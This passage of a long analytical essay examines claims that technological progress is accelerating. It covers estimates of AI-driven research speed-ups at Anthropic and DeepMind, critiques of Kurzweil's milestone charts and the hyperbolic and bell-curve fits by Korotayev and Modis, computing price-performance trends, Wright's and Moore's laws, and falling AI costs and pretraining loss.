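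METR also found that staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That happens to be roughly the gain the threshold requires over 16 points, with research effort doubling every 4.5 points. But the internal model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would make the required gain larger. METR gave the staff estimates very little weight because they came from quick informal polls, and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

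In October 2026, Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work, finding no significant overall speed-up of its AI research. It based this judgement on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), which describes the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, but people still had to work on the rest. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed.

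DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. A speed-up of that size could still be real, since it can easily go undetected in a few months of data, and 30 percent is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

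Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of DeepMind in August, placed the emphasis differently in a Financial Times interview at the end of November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed the company's faster model development and performance gains to advances in recursive self-improvement, and said that human oversight would remain essential. He may have been describing a real change, because DeepMind had released more Gemini 4 models after the October report. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not say how large the effect was, so his account cannot be compared with the October index.

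## Dated lists of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence that progress has sped up is a chart of major events that runs from the origin of life to the computer. *The Singularity Is Near* includes several versions of it. One uses a list of milestones by the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks the same list points to a slowdown.

### How the chart works

For each event, Kurzweil takes the number of years since it happened and the number between it and the next event on the list. He plots these against each other on logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by ten. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints Modis's list of 27 milestones. The table gives both numbers for eight of them.

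| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
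| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Throughout the list, the gap is between 34 and 90 percent of the event's age. The ages range from ten billion years down to fifty years. On a chart that covers more than eight powers of ten, points within so narrow a band look like a straight line.

In a dated list of milestones, the gap between one milestone and the next can't exceed the first one's age, because the next has already happened. The gap is also rarely much shorter than that age, because people who compile such lists merge events that lie close together compared with how long ago they happened. Modis combines the Cambrian explosion and the first trees, insects and reptiles into one milestone, although they are spread over more than 200 million years. He assigns the transistor and the Internet, which are less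 than fifty years apart, to separate milestones.

The rising line still shows that each tenfold span of time holds roughly the same number of events, whereas a list with one event every thousand years would have equal gaps and give a flat line. Modis lists three events between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and also three between 10 million and 100 million years ago. The critics dispute whether history really has this pattern or whether it comes from the way people look back at history.

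### Korotayev's refit

A straight line on this chart does not mean exponential growth. If major events had become twice as frequent at fixed intervals, the points would run almost flat for recent events and then shoot upward for older ones. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, tested this on Modis's list. Following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, he replaced each gap with its inverse, the number of events per year, and found that a hyperbola fits far better than an exponential:

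rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one major event per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829, and it reaches infinity in 2029. The rate doubles whenever the time left until 2029 halves, so doubling took about 65 years starting from 1900 but would take under 15 starting from 2000. Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time for the rate of paradigm shifts, which he repeats in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, is close to the formula's value for the early 2000s, but on Korotayev's curve the doubling time would keep shrinking.

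The constant 2.054 means that each gap is about 49 percent of the time left until 2029. For an ancient event, the time left until 2029 is nearly equal to its age, so the formula describes the same pattern as the table. The 2029 date depends almost entirely on the last few events. Moving it to 2000 changes the time left after the invention of agriculture by 0.3 percent, but cuts the time left after 1950 from 79 years to 50.

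Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rates vary more than a hundred-million-fold, and almost any scatter around the curve is small by comparison. By a rough calculation, 27 dates placed at random, with the same average number in each tenfold span of time, would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

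Korotayev was more impressed by a second list, which Panov had drawn up independently from entirely different sources. Many of its 20 turning points don't match Modis's, but it gives nearly the same curve, which has a constant of 1.886 and reaches infinity in 2027. Korotayev had many complaints about both authors' choices and dates, and says he began to take their work seriously only when he saw this agreement.

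Any list of about two dozen events spread over four billion years will give a constant not far from two, so the agreement between the constants is less surprising than it looks. If each event is twice as old as the next, the gap between them is half the age of the older one and the constant is two. If each is three times as old, the constant is 1.5. The dates of infinity are close partly because the lists end almost identically. Modis's last two events are dated 1950 and 1995, and Panov's 1950 and 1991. Panov got 2004 when he applied a different method to his own list.

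Starting from the Internet in 1995, Korotayev's refitted formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. For this to hold, four developments since 1995 would each have to rank with the Renaissance or the Industrial Revolution. Korotayev never expected them, because he reads the date at which the formula reaches infinity as a sign that the old pattern has to break. He thinks the slowdown began several decades ago.

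Bellina and colleagues use the same two curves. In their model, where inventions are combinations of earlier ones, the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola, but the total number rises much more slowly. On Korotayev's curve, each halving of the time left before the curve becomes infinite adds only about 1.4 milestones, whether the halving takes a billion years or a decade. Bellina and colleagues warn against using their fitted values for long-term forecasts, because real events come in separate steps.

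### What happened to the population curve

Korotayev compares the milestones with world population, for which there is a real test. Von Foerster's team fitted their hyperbola in 1960 to estimates running from AD 1 to 1958. In rounded form it is

population in millions = 215,000/(2027 − t)

The curve gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, close to the true figure of 3.7 billion. It gives 8 billion for 2000, when the world had about 6 billion, and 31 billion for 2020. The population did not reach 8 billion until 2022. Growth began to fall behind the curve in the early 1970s, more than fifty years before the date at which the curve reaches infinity, and has since followed something closer to an S-curve as birth rates fell. The curve had fit closely for nearly two thousand years, and the only sign that growth would depart from it was that an infinite population is impossible.

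Bellina and colleagues object to treating the two hyperbolas as one process, because one describes the number of people and the other describes the number of new milestones per year. Korotayev acknowledges the difference but thinks the two are linked, because more people means more inventors. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew about 2.8-fold between one of Panov's turning points and the next, while the time between turning points shrank by a similar factor. If the number of people sets the pace of milestones, milestones should have fallen behind their hyperbola when population did.

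### Modis's bell curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, set out to measure how the complexity of the world had grown. He took thirteen lists of major events from scientific sources and grouped the events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. Since nobody has an agreed measure of complexity, he defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important. The complexity that a milestone adds is therefore

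added complexity = I/gap

where I is the same constant for every milestone. Apart from that constant, this is the same quantity that Korotayev calls the rate.

Modis plotted it against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date. On that axis, exponential growth means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before. Such gaps add up to a finite total, so Modis's exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does. His alternative was the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly growth of an S-curve. The bell curve rises almost exponentially, peaks and then falls.

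The two curves fitted about equally well except at the latest point, where the exponential was too high. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be the first half of an S-curve or the run-up to a singularity. Modis chose the S-curve based on the quality of the fit and common sense. The choice greatly changes the forecast, as shown by the dates he published in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (first published in 2022).

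| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential curve | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis pointed out that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. By 2022 he could say that none of the five milestones predicted by then had appeared. Modis (2012) had also calculated in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that exponential change implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

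This is good evidence against the exponential curve, but Modis was both the forecaster and the judge. He decided there had been many small advances and none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Someone who counted the smartphone in 2007 or gene editing with CRISPR in 2012 would have found the exponential curve more accurate. Even a generous judge would struggle to find five milestones by 2021, though, and there is no more time for them on the exponential curve, because its remaining gaps add up to less than a year.

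Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the analysis for human history alone, starting with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. He combined four lists, including one from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and added suggestions from four scientists, for a total of 128 events. These fall into 14 clusters, the latest of which is AI, dated to 2023. The bell curve had put the milestone in 2033 and the exponential in 2009. Modis had named AI as one possible part of the 2033 milestone, so he was partly right about the kind of event but wrong about the date.

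The new bell curve puts the next milestone at 2050 to 2052 and the one after that at 2085 to 2092. Modis suggests the first could be a group of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects this milestone to add less complexity than AI.

Modis's forecast depends on very little data. He says the milestones from the Renaissance on largely determine the curve, because the earlier ones fit an exponential just as well as a bell curve. His dates for the major events give only five gaps since the Renaissance (287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years), and the bell curve has three adjustable constants. The peak has also moved. The 2002 fit put it at the Internet, the latest milestone at the time, and the 2025 fit puts it next to AI.

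Modis forms his clusters by sorting the events into time bins that get wider in proportion to their distance from the present, and takes the peaks as his milestones. Old events therefore need to be much further apart than recent ones to count as separate. This method alone would make the milestones crowd together towards the present, even if the underlying events did not.

### Are all milestones equally important?

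Modis's measure of complexity uses only the milestones' dates. If the dates he gives are right and all milestones are equally important, the Internet added about 14,000 times as much complexity as the control of fire, only because the next milestone came 28 years after the Internet and 400,000 years after the control of fire.

The assumption also determines whether the complexity added by each milestone is still rising. If the Internet was only 60 percent as important as the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, it added about as much complexity as either that cluster or the modern physics cluster before it, and the amount added has not risen for a century. If it was twice as important, it added more than three times as much, and there is no sign of a peak. Which is right can't be determined from the historical record, because importance has no unit of measurement.

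Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, defends the assumption that the milestones are equally important, saying that each was transformative enough to be "broadly comparable in civilizational weight" with the others. He also calls the assumption a simplification and the whole method a heuristic.

He also cites world population as outside support. His S-curve for population grows fastest in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve peaks, and a newborn takes roughly 25 years to become a productive adult. He says this doesn't prove that one causes the other. The support is weak, since the peaks of any two single-peaked curves will line up if one curve is shifted in time by the right amount.

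### Choosing and remembering events

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curve. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), Lanier also objected that the chart puts events as different as the Cambrian explosion and modern inventions into one series. He made up two other series to show how easy it is to construct one. A pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Someone else could list the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights movement and the movements of the 1960s, and conclude that moral progress would become infinite around 1969.

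Kurzweil answered that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. But his examples were computing devices, and he asked whether Lanier imagined that a calculating machine from around 1901 could beat one from 2001 on price-performance. This is a good reply about computers, since anyone can look up a machine's price and speed, but it doesn't help with the milestones, where the dispute is over which points to choose.

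Kurzweil's better defence is that he also used lists by several historians who had no stake in his theory. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber replies in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that the historians are all contemporaries and probably share a bias. For his own list, he counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and found a major development at each power of two, from modern humans spreading across the world 512 lifetimes before, through agriculture at 128 and writing at 64, to the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. Each gap was half the previous one, allowing for an error of about ten percent in the dates.

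Schmidhuber told readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963, wanted to see the convergence, and could not expect to live long past 2040. He also imagined historians in 1525 looking back on printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540.

He suggests that people and societies may give the same amount of memory to each successively longer stretch of the past, so that events from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as those from four to eight. A list would then have the same number of events in every doubling of age, which is the pattern behind Korotayev's hyperbola. An observer at any date would find a hyperbola that reached infinity close to that date.

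The two explanations predict different gaps between milestones in old lists. If Korotayev's curve described the real pace of events, a historian in 1525 should have found gaps of about 245 years between recent milestones. Schmidhuber's imaginary historian finds gaps of 48 and 24 years. Comparing real lists from different centuries would therefore be a much better test than fitting another curve to modern lists.

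Modis raised the same possibility in a 2012 essay, after a woman told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. In 2025 he gave two reasons to think that fading memory is not the main explanation. People should remember the handful of most important events, and his curve depends mostly on the period since the Renaissance, from which they are unlikely to have forgotten anything so important.

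These points address forgotten events but not overrated recent ones. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) notes that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. This error is most likely to affect Modis's last two or three milestones, which have the most influence on where the peak falls.

Memory can't explain the whole pattern, however. A society with cities or writing 200,000 years ago would have left remains, and archaeologists have found none. Major change did speed up from the long Stone Age to the past 10,000 years. The lists are too subjective to show whether it has sped up in the last two or three centuries, since the answer depends on a handful of events.

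### Extending the line to the present

Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before he published it. Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. He broadly agreed with Kurzweil about AI, but asked why, if so, the singularity was forty years away rather than imminent.

Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, because the time axis measures years before the present and can never reach the future. He said the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. A forecast needs time on a linear scale, as in his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phone.

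Kurzweil was right that Drum's extension of the chart is meaningless. The gaps on the chart are always a similar fraction of the age, so a point one month ago lands near a gap of a week or two. But this undermines the chart too, since its straight line already depends on measuring every age from the present. Kurzweil's reply also means the chart is not evidence for or against exponential growth, which his law requires.

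The writer Kevin Kelly generalised the objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium that he reposted twenty years later. He argued that such a chart points to "now" whenever someone draws it, and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 with the singularity due in 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the point doesn't depend on him.)

If the events after the Industrial Revolution are removed from Modis's list and ages are measured from 1800, 23 gaps remain. All of them are still between 34 and 93 percent of the event's age, so the chart looks the same as it does when ages are measured from 2000. Kelly is right about how the chart looks, but he goes too far in concluding that acceleration always produces this illusion. In a list with a fixed standard of importance, the gaps could shrink faster or slower than the observer's distance from them.

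In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) again called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth, and he compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past. He does not use the milestone chart to date the singularity, so objections to the date at which the chart's trend reaches infinity don't affect his forecast for the 2040s.

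In his reply to Modis, printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil narrowed the law further, to the claim that basic measures of the capacity and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially across successive paradigms. Modis had cited American economic output, population and car accidents as cases where growth levelled off. Kurzweil dismissed them as irrelevant because they are not information technologies. By that standard, the invention of agriculture and the Cambrian explosion are irrelevant too, and the evidence for the law has to come from measurements of devices.

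## Cost and performance curves

Computing is the strongest case for the law, because anyone can look up a machine's cost and speed. Kurzweil also published a formula for progress in computing that is exact enough to test against later machines.

### Kurzweil's 49 machines

Moore's law applies only to chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. Transistors also switch faster as they shrink, so in 2001 Kurzweil said that both the number of transistors on a chip and their speed double every two years, which doubles computing power every year.

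He considered transistor counts too narrow a measure, because better design also makes chips faster. His own chart shows how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines belong to five paradigms: the tabulators of the 1890 census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's points curve upward, and he fitted this formula to them:

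calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The exponent of ten itself grows exponentially, so the formula is a double exponential. The table gives the formula's value and implied doubling time at each date.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1930 | 10^−2.3 | 2.8 years |
| 1958 | 10^1.2 | 2.0 years |
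| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 10.5 months |

The bend in the curve strongly affects forecasts. On a logarithmic plot, a straight line through the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 would reach 10^13 in 2025, while the formula reaches 10^16.7, about 5,000 times as much. Kurzweil's claim that growth is speeding up therefore depends on whether the bend is real and whether it continued after 2000.

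### The twentieth century: a bend or a break

The economist William Nordhaus built an independent series, which he published in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) and revised in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He began with clerks doing sums by hand and counted the cost of labour as well as machines. He found only about a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computing power per dollar grew by an average of 55 percent a year, doubling every 1.6 years.

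Kurzweil's formula has price-performance growing by an average of 50 percent a year from 1940 to 2000, which is close to Nordhaus's figure for the age of electronic computers, but the two differ widely for earlier years. The formula gives a rise of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, far more than Nordhaus estimates for a whole century. One likely reason is that Kurzweil divides a machine's speed by its purchase price, which leaves out the wages of the operator an early calculator needed. Those wages kept the cost of a calculation high even when the machine was cheap.

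Nordhaus's figures show a single jump around the 1940s, when electronics arrived, whereas Kurzweil sees smooth acceleration across the century. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues give Kurzweil some support in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They examined six long series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject steady exponential growth in all six series, but could not reject growth with a shrinking doubling time in any of them. However, a single jump in the middle of a long series would also make steady growth fit badly. Nagy and colleagues also doubted that the trends could last.

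### Computing since 2000

Kurzweil said that his figures from 2000 onward assume the calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Modern chips are a fair test of his figures because their makers design them for such calculations. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 840 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 10^14.6 per $1,000. The formula gives 10^16.7 for 2025, about 120 times as much.

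Two corrections to this comparison roughly cancel out. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and adjusting for inflation since 2000 nearly doubles the card's performance per dollar. But he counts one calculation per neural connection, which takes a multiplication and an addition, and Nvidia counts those as two operations. The card performs only 105 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and by that measure it falls short by a factor of about a thousand.

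Data-centre chips also fall short of the formula. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Rubin chip would perform up to 50 quadrillion operations a second in a 4-bit format. The chip would have to sell for about $500 to match the formula's value for 2026, but AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, an overview of publications by the research group Epoch AI.

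The graphics card's 120-fold shortfall amounts to a delay of about six years, since the formula passed 10^14.6 in 2018. Kurzweil had argued that even large errors in such figures shift his dates by only a few years. That defence works if computing follows the formula with a fixed delay, but the delay has been growing. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that, across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, the operations per second a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. The formula called for a doubling about once a year over that period. Epoch AI's later analysis of AI hardware found a gain of about 30 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

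The growth rate rose during the twentieth century, whether gradually or in one jump, and then fell. It fell mainly because, from the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer shrink transistors and run them faster without producing more heat per unit of chip area. Processor clock speeds settled at a few billion cycles a second. Kurzweil had counted two doublings in 2001, one in transistor count and one in speed. Only the transistor count kept doubling, about every two years.

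Designers have made up part of the loss with shorter number formats. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform, but a 32-bit number can be halved only five times before it reaches one bit. Cheaper arithmetic also lowers the price of a chip less than it used to, because memory is a growing share of the cost. Memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

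### Moore's and Wright's laws as forecasting rules

Forecasters have turned Moore's observation into a general rule, under which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. The percentage can be 40 for one technology and 3 for another. An older rule comes from the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the number built. In general form, Wright's law is

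cost = C × x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the rate of learning. With b at 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent.

Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, while under Wright's law they fall as total production grows. Suppose a factory has made a million units, its latest ones cost $100 each, and each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20 percent. If total production doubles every year, the unit cost falls to $41 after four years. If the factory instead makes a million units a year, the same fall takes fifteen years.

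Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in practice, because if cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law also gives a constant percentage fall in cost per year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. For each technology, they made a forecast using only the data up to a past date and compared it with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The rules gave such similar results because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially.

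A falling cost does not show that technology advances by itself at a fixed pace. If Wright's law is correct, the smooth cost curve depends on ever-growing sales and will flatten when the market stops expanding.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with a downward trend, in which each year's surprise stays in the price for good. In simplified form, the typical error of a forecast, measured on the logarithm of cost, is

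K × √(T + T²/m)

T is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of past data, and K is the usual size of the yearly surprises. The first term under the root accounts for future surprises, and the second for error in estimating the trend.

Solar panels have roughly the record of a technology whose cost has fallen 10 percent a year for 30 years, with yearly deviations from that trend of about 15 percent. For such a technology, the best forecast is that the cost will fall to about an eighth of its current level in 20 years. The typical error is a factor of 2.4 (0.87 on the logarithmic scale), and there is about one chance in three that the true cost will differ from the forecast by more than that, in either direction. The full formula also accounts for the tendency of deviations to carry over from one year to the next, which makes the error larger.

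Farmer and Lafond found that this method worked well for 53 technologies. They started with 66 and excluded those without a clear trend of improvement. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their results show only how to forecast technologies that improve steadily, not what share of all technologies do so.

### How fast most technologies improve

*Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) comes closer to covering all of technology. It sorts about 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that perform the same function by the same principles. It then uses the position of each domain's patents in the citation network to estimate how fast the domain's performance improves. Domains with more central patents tend to improve faster.

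Estimated rates of improvement range from about 2 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to more than 200 percent a year, for some kinds of network software. More than 80 percent of the domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. The estimate for integrated circuits is 42 percent, close to a doubling every two years. The domains that improve faster are mostly software and algorithms.

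Over an engineer's career of forty years, these differences become vast.

| Improvement per year | Doubling time | Improvement over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2.2-fold |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 45-fold |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 7,500-fold |
| 42% | 2.0 years | 1.2 million-fold |

Every row of the table shows exponential growth, so in that sense Kurzweil is right that the returns of most technologies grow exponentially. But this is a weak claim, because growth of 2 percent a year is also exponential. His forecasts require rates at least as fast as those in the bottom row.

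The patent estimates are indirect. Researchers had tested the method on about 30 domains with measured performance, where the rates ran from about 3 to 65 percent a year, so estimates above 200 percent lie far outside the tested range. Even without those high estimates, a large majority of domains improve slowly and a small group built around information improves quickly.

### When a curve flattens

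Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm reaches its limits, and his argument depends on a new one taking over. This happened in computing for most of the twentieth century, but less reliably in other fields.

The speed records that Toffler cited in 1970 stopped rising soon afterward. The American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set the record for a crewed jet aircraft, 2,193 miles an hour, in 1976, and no one has broken it. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles an hour from 1976 to 2003, but today's airliners cruise at under 600. The inflation-adjusted cost of building an American nuclear reactor rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and no new design has reversed the trend.

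Successive technologies have made lighting more efficient. Filament bulbs produce about 15 lumens of light per watt, fluorescent tubes about 100, and the best light-emitting diodes more than 200. But no source of good white light can produce much more than about 350 lumens per watt, because at that point nearly all the electricity becomes visible light. Any later paradigm would therefore be less than twice as efficient as the best diodes.

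DNA sequencing is an information technology, so it falls within the narrower version of the law that Kurzweil later defended. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, as new machines replaced the older method. It then stayed between about $4,000 and $8,000 for three years before dropping again. The long-run fall is very large, but new sequencing technologies arrived at irregular intervals and brought very unequal gains.

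Kurzweil also predicted in 2001 that shrinking transistors would end as a strategy by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would obviously follow. Chipmakers still shrink transistors, though more slowly and at greater expense. Flash memory did become three-dimensional. Samsung began selling chips with 24 layers of memory cells in 2013, and the industry passed 300 layers in 2024. Processors are only partly three-dimensional. Engineers now build transistors upright and stack memory beside or on top of processors, but the processor itself still has essentially one layer of transistors. The carbon-nanotube circuits that Kurzweil was especially hopeful about have not reached the market.

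A defender could reply that other technologies now serve the same function. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's work, and video calls replaced some business flights. This has some merit, since people want the information or the meeting more than the speed. But if defenders can redefine the function whenever a curve flattens, no evidence could count against the claim that a successor always takes over. When the function is fixed in advance, a successor often appears, but sometimes none does for half a century.

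### The falling cost of AI

AI currently has the steepest curves. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. Across all five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

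They say a 13-fold yearly fall in cost is four times faster than the fall for DNA sequencing and six times faster than for computing. These multiples make sense if they are comparing halving times, since a cost that falls 13-fold a year halves about every three months.

| Technology | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 13 months |
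| Computing, to 2001 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 15 years |

The series cover different periods, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out. The computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, before the boom in solar power. The AI series is much shorter. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the 13-fold rate from 2023, and the evidence for the two years before that is coarser.

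The length of a series matters here because the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score drops 66 percent a quarter at first but only 32 percent a quarter two years later, which is a change from 75-fold to less than fivefold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall would then come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

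The estimate also depends heavily on the test. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at five- to tenfold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Chips improve by only about 30 percent a year, so most of the saving must come from better algorithms, smaller models and price competition.

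Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms alone cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. The time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

### Computing capacity

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity, which is a separate measure from the cost of computing, was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months. The November figure counts 8-bit operations. If the January figure used a different measure, that may explain part of the apparent slowdown.

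Even at the slower pace, capacity grows much faster than chips improve. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year and capacity grows 2.6-fold, spending has to double every year. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending, as in Kurzweil's second feedback loop, where better technology attracts more spending. This cannot last long, because spending would soon outgrow the economy.

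The same chips can also show quite different growth depending on the measure. Epoch AI found that over the same year the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. That measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which had improved more than raw arithmetic.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure success by the loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that solved major open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76.

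*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, excluding OpenAI's internal model, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old pace and under eight months at the new one.

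This looks like the self-reinforcing acceleration that Kurzweil describes, but OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and several increases in scale arrived together. If so, the average pace from 2022 to 2026 is more informative than either line. A few months of data after a long plateau are not enough to distinguish a burst of delayed progress from a lasting change.

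The plateau may be partly an artefact. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden real progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of held-out data is small.

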